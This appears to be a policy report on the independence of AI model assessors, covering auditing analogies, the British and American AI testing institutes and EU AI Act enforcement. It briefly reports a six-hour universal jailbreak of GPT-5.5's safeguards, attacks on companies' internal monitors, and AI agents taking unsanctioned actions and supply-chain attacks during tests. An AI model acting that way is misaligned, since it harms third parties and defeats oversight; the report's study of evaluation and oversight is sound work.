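The effect on pollution may not carry over to AI at all. Plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, but AI assessors' reports are seldom backed by such a threat. There are also too few frontier developers to run a comparable experiment on them, so for now the evidence has to come from other industries.

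### Credit ratings, Enron and the 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. A few banks brought repeat business, so V was large. A bank could show a security to several agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used, which made r high. Few investors could check the ratings themselves, and rising house prices hid the errors for years, so p was low.

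Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, so the agency had people who could have produced better ratings.

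Concern for their reputations did not restrain the credit rating agencies enough, because three firms dominated the market and many investors' rules required ratings, so customers had few alternatives. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle American government claims over its ratings, and it is still one of the largest agencies. AI assurance could have the same problem. If a regulator has only two competent assessors, both will know that it will hesitate to suspend either of them.

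In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge banks for initial reviews whether or not the banks used the ratings. This reduced the reward for a favourable rating, but the banks still chose which agency to ask next time.

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, is harder to fit into the model. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work, but this was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion a year. Even if Andersen expected ten more years of Enron's fees and was certain to lose them by objecting, the loss would have been about $520 million, or one-eighteenth of a single year's revenue. Objecting would have been the better financial choice if the chance of detection was above roughly 6 per cent. Enron collapsed in 2001,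 and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards.

One explanation is that the decision-makers at Andersen faced different incentives from the firm as a whole. A partner whose career depended on Enron had a very large personal stake in keeping it as a client, while thousands of colleagues shared the eventual loss. In 2001 Andersen took Carl Bass, an internal expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, off Enron matters after Enron complained. Safeguards therefore have to protect individual assessors as well as the organisation's budget.

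Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed every term in the model. The Act barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, which lowered V. It gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, which should lower r, and it requires the lead partner to hand over to a colleague after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which raises p by inspecting the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. The PCAOB can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies, which raises D.

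The company under audit still pays its auditor. Three former heads of America's securities regulator had supported mandatory rotation of entire audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

The tie between assessor and manufacturer was even closer for the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. The MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

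A Boeing employee acting for the FAA had her career at stake, and her managers had a great deal of influence over it. In a 2016 internal survey later obtained by congressional investigators, about four in ten of the employees who replied reported undue pressure. But incentives explain only part of the failure, because even a fully independent official cannot report a fault that the company has hidden from her. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about it.

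After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over which employees could act for it and penalised managers who interfered with them. AI developers are now bringing outsiders into their offices. Kalkar and colleagues report that OpenAI, like Anthropic, promised to do so in September 2026. An evaluator paid by her own organisation depends on the developer much less than a Boeing employee depended on Boeing. But she may spend every working day among the developer's engineers, whereas auditors in Gujarat visited each plant for about three days a year. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can help anyway, but not how well they would work for evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff. It would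 be sensible for colleagues who have not worked at the company to review embedded evaluators' drafts.

### Safeguards for AI assessors

Having a third party assign assessors is probably the most valuable safeguard at present, because it lowers r without requiring agreement on how to measure risk. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund could pick an assessor at random from those it has approved. The developer could object to the choice only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or poor security.

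However, assessors would then want to please whoever assigns them. If developers controlled the fund, they could still collectively steer work towards lenient assessors. A lottery limits this, but somebody still has to decide who enters it. A developer could also cooperate only grudgingly with an assessor it disliked, so assigned assessors also need a firm right of access.

Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between assurance and other work, such as consulting. An assessor may recommend repairs in its report but should not sell them, because it would later have to judge its own work. An assessor that sells practice tasks to a developer for training its models has the same conflict. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so arrangements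 like this would test whether such a boundary works in practice.

Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could meet this limit. An assessor with equal income from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to pay. The assessor could take on customers outside frontier AI, or the limit could be higher at first. Enron's share of Andersen's fees was well below such a limit, so individual assessors need protection even when no client supplies a large share of the firm's income.

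Brundage and colleagues argue that cooling-off periods should apply to moves in both directions between developers and assurance bodies. Someone who has just left a developer may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues or their own work, and someone who hopes to join one may avoid offending it. The cooling-off period is harder to enforce for people leaving an assurance body, because the body has little power over former staff. It could pay them for six months while they wait, or developers could agree not to hire anyone who had recently assessed them. The second option would cost the assurance body nothing, but might discourage people from becoming assessors.

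Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and should start immediately. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access, pay that depends on results, and recusal. The conditions come from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, and according to Brundage and colleagues, they require evaluators to disclose conflicts, including financial dependence. Developers sometimes do not name their outside evaluators. A useful disclosure would also cover free computing, shareholdings, recent jobs and who could have stopped publication. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and a reader who learns that an assessor depends on a developer still doesn't know how much to discount the report.

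Board members can also have conflicts of interest. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of their own. For example, a professor may join the board with no ties to AI companies and be advising one two years later. Board members should therefore have to declare their interests every year, and public members should lose that status if they take money from a developer. Brundage and colleagues would draw much of the board of an AI version of the PCAOB from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Without outside members, established audit firms might write rules that keep out competitors.

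Such a body could inspect assessors by having a second team repeat an audit. It should begin with the facts that two teams can establish reliably, and record how often honest teams disagree about the rest. Those records would eventually show which judgements are consistent enough to support penalties. The second team would need the right to see everything the first team saw. If developers could refuse, inspections would be least likely at the companies with the most to hide.

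### Who would be left to do the work

Many frontier AI experts have worked for a developer or hold shares in one, so strict independence rules could exclude much of an already small field. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* defends movement between industry and its overseers for this reason. The commenter argues that financial regulators hire people from Wall Street because they need staff who understand the financial system. The 737 MAX case partly supports this argument, since an overseer who knows much less than the company has to rely on what the company tells them.

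The objection that too few qualified people would remain is strong against a blanket ban on recent developer employees, but most conflicts of interest concern only one company. Suppose the field has 100 qualified people, 60 of whom recently left one of four developers, 15 from each. Banning all recent employees would leave 40 people, while barring them only from assessing their former employer would leave 85 for each developer's audit.

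Shares need a stricter rule, because someone who owns part of a rival could gain from a harsh report. If six of the 15 people from each company still hold its shares, 18 of the remaining 85 own part of a rival. Barring those 18 from leading the audit would still leave 67 possible leaders. These people often cannot sell their shares, because many developers are private companies. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but let other team members hold them if they disclose them.

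Brundage and colleagues would also let recent employees of a developer work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. For example, a former Calder engineer could explain how its monitoring software records agents' actions, while someone else decided whether the monitoring was adequate. She would be useful because she knew where to look. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might in practice just sign what the engineer wrote. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings personally, and cite research on financial auditing in which this improved results.

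The rules should probably start with strict conditions for the few people who choose assessors, lead audits and approve reports, and looser ones for the specialists who help them. As more people enter the field, the overseer could extend the strict conditions to the specialists. It should set in advance the date when each exception will be reviewed, because assessors who benefit from an exception will have an incentive to say that specialists are still scarce.

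## Government institutes that test but cannot enforce

Taxpayers fund Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, so the two institutes avoid some of the conflicts of interest that private assessors face. But neither can make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, and both answer to politicians who can change their instructions.

### Two offices inside government departments

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Neither began as a separate legal body with a founding statute, so ministers and officials could easily rename them and change their priorities.

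AISI tests models for dangerous abilities, tests their safeguards, researches how to keep AI systems under control, and advises the government. CAISI develops tests and supports standards for advanced AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST (2025) also describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. These two roles conflict slightly, because as a contact point CAISI has to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

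Access to unreleased models depends on agreements with their developers. The AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It needs no agreement to test models whose weights anyone can download. For example, it tested the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found them about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute therefore depends most on developers' goodwill to test the strongest models.

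The developer receives detailed findings, which it can use to fix its safeguards. Officials receive advice, and AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use the same models. The public sees only what the institute and the developer choose to publish.

### GPT-5.5, from delivery to publication

Before launching GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave AISI two versions of the model, one representative of the planned release and one that refused fewer requests about hacking. With both, AISI could measure the model's abilities separately from its safeguards.

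AISI started with narrow tasks that each tested a particular hacking skill. OpenAI reports in its system card that, with five attempts at each expert-level task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent (±12.9 percentage points) and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4 per cent (±19.8). These figures would be consistent with solving 19 and 15 tasks out of 21. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on narrow tasks, but noted that its lead was within the margin of error.

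The next test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's card reports one success in ten attempts. AISI announced two in ten on 30 April, compared with three in ten for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The more important result was that a second company's model could complete the attack only weeks after the first had done so.

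AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself, provided someone had already gained access. The simulated network lacked many of the defences that real ones have, and the model failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. But AISI limited each attempt at the network attack to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might therefore do better.

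AISI also attacked the safeguards. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a method that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in longer exchanges in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it sent AISI was misconfigured, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

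OpenAI released the model anyway. It reports that its final safeguards blocked every severe jailbreak that other outside testers found and verified, but those testers may not have used AISI's method. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the failed check. Still, nobody could require it to send AISI a working version and wait for the result, even though AISI had needed only six hours to break the earlier safeguards.

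CAISI received a similar pair of versions and tested both biological and hacking abilities. The card is much less informative about the American results than about the British ones. OpenAI's summary of CAISI's hacking tests gives no scores. It reports that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on two sets of tests, but that specialists who probed the model by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

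### Why keep testing apart from enforcement?

One argument is that developers share more with an institute that cannot punish them. If a test could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would want to check everything its engineers sent, and the engineers would have less reason to point out weaknesses. AISI has no power to demand access, yet it has received versions of models with fewer safeguards, and in July 2026 it described attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows what the same companies would have given a regulator.

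Researchers may also prefer an institute without enforcement duties because they can publish papers and release software there, whereas a regulator's staff may spend years preparing one case and be unable to discuss it. But AISI also offers early access to models and a lot of computing power, and it is hard to tell which of these advantages attracts researchers most.

A separate institute can also advise several regulators. A finding that a model can break into company networks matters to the regulators of banks, power stations and hospitals. If the testers worked for the banking regulator, they would probably concentrate on banks. An institute that doesn't approve models also has no approval to defend if a model turns out to be dangerous.

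Voluntary testing works worst for the models that most need it, because a developer with a worrying model can send it late, withhold the version without safeguards, or stop cooperating. When the institute finds a serious fault, it can publish its findings and hope that customers, journalists or regulators respond. Publication puts some pressure on the company, but much less if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

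Governments sometimes have more influence over releases than their formal powers give them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July only after the federal government approved. This is some evidence that bad test results can have consequences. But when approval is informal, a company may not know what standard it has to meet or how long a decision will take, and it has no clear way to appeal. Officials could also be harsher on companies they dislike.

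A body can have the power to obtain information without the power to punish, though the debate often treats the two as one. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can subpoena evidence but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to its safety recommendations within 90 days, and the law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

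An AI institute could similarly have the power to demand a model and the relevant records. A separate regulator would decide what to do about the findings and have to explain its decision by a fixed date. Some developers would supply only the legal minimum, so the institute would lose some of the informal cooperation it has now. That loss seems acceptable, because voluntary cooperation can end just when a model becomes dangerous.

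Someone outside the institute should also be able to investigate it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that, during a routine hacking test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It changed its security arrangements and in October published its own study of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI was right to disclose the incident, but an outside investigation would be more convincing than its own study, as it would be if the incident had happened at a developer.

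### Independence from government

In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the American change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

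Neither institute stopped testing dangerous abilities, as the work on GPT-5.5 shows. AISI has also continued to study subjects that its new name doesn't suggest, such as models' tendency to flatter users. But a government that chooses which risks its institute examines can avoid an awkward finding without interfering in a test. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting this, because there would be no suppressed report to leak.

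Ministers also have other interests in the companies, such as the credits OpenAI and Anthropic have promised for Britain's biological threats laboratory. So far there is little sign that such deals have softened AISI's reports. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A finding that embarrassed the government, for example about a model a department had already bought, would better test AISI's independence from ministers.

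CAISI has had more trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left in less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, who took over in April 2026, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months.

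A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of CAISI and expected to announce a permanent head within weeks. ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation, reported in September that Raman still led both bodies. The department had apparently not named a permanent head by early December, more than four months after Fall resigned.

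Even if the official explanation is right, having an acting head leaves CAISI in a weak position. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and had been NIST's director for only three weeks when Fall left. Developers and other agencies have less reason to settle long-term arrangements with an acting head, since the next head may want something different.

### The June 2026 order

Meanwhile, the White House gave much of the responsibility for early testing to other agencies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a voluntary system with four main steps:

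1. Officials develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies.
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
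4. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

It makes sense to involve the NSA because its staff know how foreign governments attack computers, and because classified tests are less likely to end up in a model's training data. But hacking ability alone determines which models are covered, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing dangerous viruses but was poor at hacking would fall outside the system, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The public would also struggle to judge a classified measurement, and the order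 provides for officials to share results with developers only "as appropriate".

Thirty days may be enough for a test like AISI's of GPT-5.5, but it is probably too short to find serious faults, wait for fixes and test them thoroughly. An earlier draft of the order had a much longer review period, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). In early July the government was negotiating voluntary standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for releases and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. AI company leaders signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September. Trump has called it "morally binding", which implies that a company could break it without breaking the law.

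### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None of these four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, so CAISI has no obvious representative among them.

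The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027. As Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports, the members agreed at the same meeting to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover:

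- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability"

This list covers more than the hacking abilities in the June order. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, but Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In a joint statement, the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate repairs. It isn't clear what they could do to a company that ignored them.

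Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were to run a working group on the September accord together. Cairncross left in November, and Matishak (2026) reports in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* that Clayton will also fill that post until the Senate confirms a successor. Unless the White House changes the arrangement, he will hold both jobs responsible for the working group until then. This may speed up decisions, but it leaves fewer officials in a position to disagree.

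In December 2026, CAISI was still the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating advanced models, but the NSA decided which models the June order covered and the White House task force was working out the wider policy. CAISI's technical work may influence both, but CAISI does not control how they use the results.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

For most of the past century, Congress usually protected an agency from the White House by putting several commissioners in charge and allowing the president to remove them only for serious failings. The 1914 law that created the FTC, for example, limited the grounds to "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired one of the commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without alleging any of these. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the firing was lawful, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies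 long considered independent* (2026) reports.

The decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, came on 29 June 2026 and overturned the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026), the president can now fire, without giving a cause, the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception because of the long tradition of independent national banks.

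The ruling changes little for CAISI, which the commerce secretary already controlled. It matters more for proposals to create a new AI agency. Gadinis points out that several rival plans, including a new cabinet department and an office that could block a model's release, would put in charge a federal official whom the president could fire at will. He prefers an independent standards board and outside auditors.

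He is clearly right about an agency that licenses models or fines companies. An institute that only tests and reports is a harder case, because it arguably exercises no executive power. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power" (Michigan Public, 2026), but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, which have little in common with a testing institute. Congress should probably assume that the president could fire the institute's director. If Congress tries to protect her anyway, it is most likely to succeed by giving her no enforcement power, which is another argument for keeping testing separate from enforcement.

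### Protections that could still work

Other protections are available, and they work against different kinds of interference.

| Protection | What it makes harder | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Abolishing the institute or changing its purpose by announcement | Persuade the legislature to amend the statute or stop the funding |
| Fixed term for the director | Replacing her after each election | Fire her early, unless the law validly limits dismissal |
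| Multi-year budget | Punishing an unwelcome report with a cut the next year | Reopen the budget |
| Legal duty to publish | Suppressing a finding | Classify it, or stop the institute from testing the subject |

A statute is of little use to an institute without funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding without repealing the law. A budget plan not backed by a statute can also change quickly, as AISI's has.

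A fixed term gives little protection by itself. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but presidents can fire directors sooner and have done so. Britain has more freedom to limit dismissals because *Slaughter* does not apply there. Its Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes economic forecasts and judges whether the government is on course to meet its budget targets, has a founding statute and a legal right to government information. The chancellor can dismiss its chair only with the consent of a parliamentary committee. The office is a good model for AISI because both produce technical findings that ministers may dislike but that they cannot enforce themselves.

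The United States could instead put an institute under Congress, like the Congressional Budget Office, whose director the president cannot fire. This would probably be constitutional if the institute only issued reports, since the Constitution bars Congress from carrying out the laws itself. But the institute would depend on the White House for classified information about threats, and Congress could also withdraw its support, as it did when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

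A smaller reform would be a law requiring CAISI to publish an unclassified summary of every test within a fixed time, including whether the developer let CAISI check any repairs. The president could still fire the director, but the next director would have the same duty.

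## The European Union's regulator and its technical experts

The European Union lets the same authority examine AI models and punish their developers. Its executive, the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI through a department called the AI Office. The AI Office can demand access to a model and test it, or outside experts can test it on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can then order changes, take the model off the market or fine the developer.

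Under the AI Act of 2024, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and the Commission can designate others with equivalent capabilities.

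These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the powers to evaluate models, demand measures and impose fines. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the Omnibus's changes, and none are in the European Commission's *Article 92*, *Article 93* or *Article 101*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also widened the AI Office's enforcement role. The office now supervises, for example, AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

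### From a suspicion to a fine

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, sells a model in Europe, and people begin to suspect that the model can break into hospital networks by itself. The AI Office might learn of this from Calder's incident report, a business that builds on the model, a whistleblower, or its Scientific Panel of outside experts.

The AI Office would probably start with a technical dialogue with Calder. The European Commission calls such dialogues a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

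If talks fail, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91, such as the results of Calder's own hacking tests. It can fine Calder for ignoring the demand or giving a misleading answer.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so if Calder's documents do not show whether the company is complying, so Calder gains little by sending useless ones. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, without first asking for documents.

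*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the access to include source code, the model's weights, the computers that host the model, and anything else that Calder's employees can see. The Commission can also require Calder to switch off logging that would reveal the tests. METR's "employee-like access" to Anthropic is similarly deep, but Anthropic can end it.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, drawing them from the Scientific Panel, a standing list or public procurement. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months, but a recent contract does not automatically exclude them. Calder may object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment. This system is close to the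 reform that worked in Gujarat, where polluting plants lost the right to choose their auditors.

If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require Calder to reduce that risk, for example with better filters on hacking requests. The Commission can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If Calder offers suitable commitments first, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A recall would work well for a model that runs on Calder's servers, but it could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

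Article 101 allows the Commission to fine developers for intentional or negligent breaches, including a refusal to give access. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Calder, with a turnover of €2 billion, could be fined up to €60 million. For any developer with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million. Calder would see the Commission's preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

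All this could take longer than the commercial life of a model. In urgent cases the Commission can therefore keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there appears to be a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. For a model with a dangerous new ability, this power is probably more useful than the fine.

### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, almost a year after inviting applications. They serve for two years and can be reappointed. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required each member to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in a field such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or the measurement of computing power.

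Nationality also affected who was selected. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) calls for one to three members from each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 places for people from elsewhere. The European Commission's membership list shows 11 such members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage of AVERI. Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is one of the Swedish members.

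Members may not work for, or have a contract with, any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They must declare their jobs, advisory posts and research funding from the past five years, along with their current investments and relevant interests of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations. The ban applies to members personally, so a member who works for a nonprofit that has a contract with a developer should declare the connection but is not clearly disqualified. A stricter rule would have excluded some of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

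The panel has less protection from the Commission, which appoints the members, can dismiss them, and appoints the chair after the panel makes a recommendation. The AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat. The Office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, is also on the panel's membership list. This overlap may help the two bodies work together, but the panel would be better placed to criticise the AI Office without it.

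The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules. A majority of members must vote for an alert, which means 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

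If the panel wants to see a developer's documents before issuing an alert, a third of its members must support the request and show that the panel could not do its task without the documents. The AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may read the documents. So when the panel votes on an alert about Calder, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would have to rely on what three colleagues could tell them.

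The rules on pay also do little to encourage alerts. Members receive expenses, and a fee if they lead or contribute to a task the AI Office has requested. They may start work on an alert themselves, but apparently without a fee. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the same regulation does not require it to do so when it closes an alert. A short written reply, published where possible, would make it harder for the Office to ignore an inconvenient warning.

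The panel is therefore very different from a standing laboratory such as AISI, which has full-time staff, computers and tests. A laboratory can run its tests on each new model, so it can notice when one suddenly does much better than the previous one. The panel's members mostly have other jobs, and the panel has no right to test a model on its own initiative. It can advise the AI Office to simulate an attack on a hospital network, but someone else has to build and maintain the simulation. The Commission can appoint individual members to carry out an evaluation, but it must then check whether this conflicts with their other work for the panel.

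### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Most outside testing in Europe should happen without any order from the Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. Most of the relevant developers have signed, but Meta refused in 2025. A developer that does not sign has to show in another way that it complies.

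Developers of the most capable models agree to have independent external evaluators test each model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. Developers must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission.

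There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with acceptable risk, so Calder need not hire evaluators again if it releases a smaller, less capable version of a model that has been through the full process. The second covers a developer that has looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

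A developer that uses either exception must justify it in its model report to the AI Office. If it found no evaluator, it must also account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second requirement is a good one because it makes a failed search count slightly against releasing the model, though it is hard to say how much. Calder could write that it had considered the missing evaluation and still found the risk acceptable, and the AI Office would need considerable expertise to disagree.

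The Code continues to apply after a model's release, when signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. This promise resembles the safe harbour that Bommasani and colleagues recommend for American researchers, but it is weaker than a law because the Code is voluntary.

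### The argument over compulsory assessment

External assessment was probably the most disputed part of the Code during drafting. In March 2025 the think tank Interface published Soder and Oueslati's case for making external assessment compulsory, which proposed the four-week search. The final Code mentions an equivalent period, 20 business days, but only as an example. It does not include the accreditation scheme for evaluators that they also wanted.

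They argued mainly that testers of general-purpose models have a great deal of freedom in choosing methods. A developer that does all its own testing both designs the tests and grades the results. If Calder tests its model's hacking skills with only a few short attempts at each task, it can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything.

Soder and Oueslati also argued that compulsory assessment would help European businesses. A car manufacturer can usually insist that its suppliers certify their parts, but a start-up with 20 employees has no such power over a large AI developer, which offers its model on a "take it or leave it" basis. One assessment of the model would save thousands of customers from investigating it separately. This is a good argument, though customers would still have to test their own products.

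Industry representatives opposed the requirement. One legal objection is that the requirement goes further than the Act, whose introductory text permits either internal or independent external testing. Developers can also object that outside testing delays releases, adds costs and exposes trade secrets. Soder and Oueslati answered that the cost is minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. The evaluators' fee is indeed small for such companies, but a delay of a few weeks may cost a developer far more if a competitor releases a similar model first.

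The shortage of evaluators is a more serious objection. If six developers each released three new models a year, and each model needed separate assessments for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, there would be 72 assessments a year. If each took five people a month, they would occupy about 30 people full-time. A field of a few hundred people could manage this, so the shortage does not justify making all assessment optional. But few of those people are biologists, and developers often release models within weeks of one another. It is therefore reasonable for now that the Code exempts developers who search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The AI Office could make this exemption harder to abuse by publishing a list of qualified evaluators and asking them whether the developer claiming it had contacted them, and on what terms.

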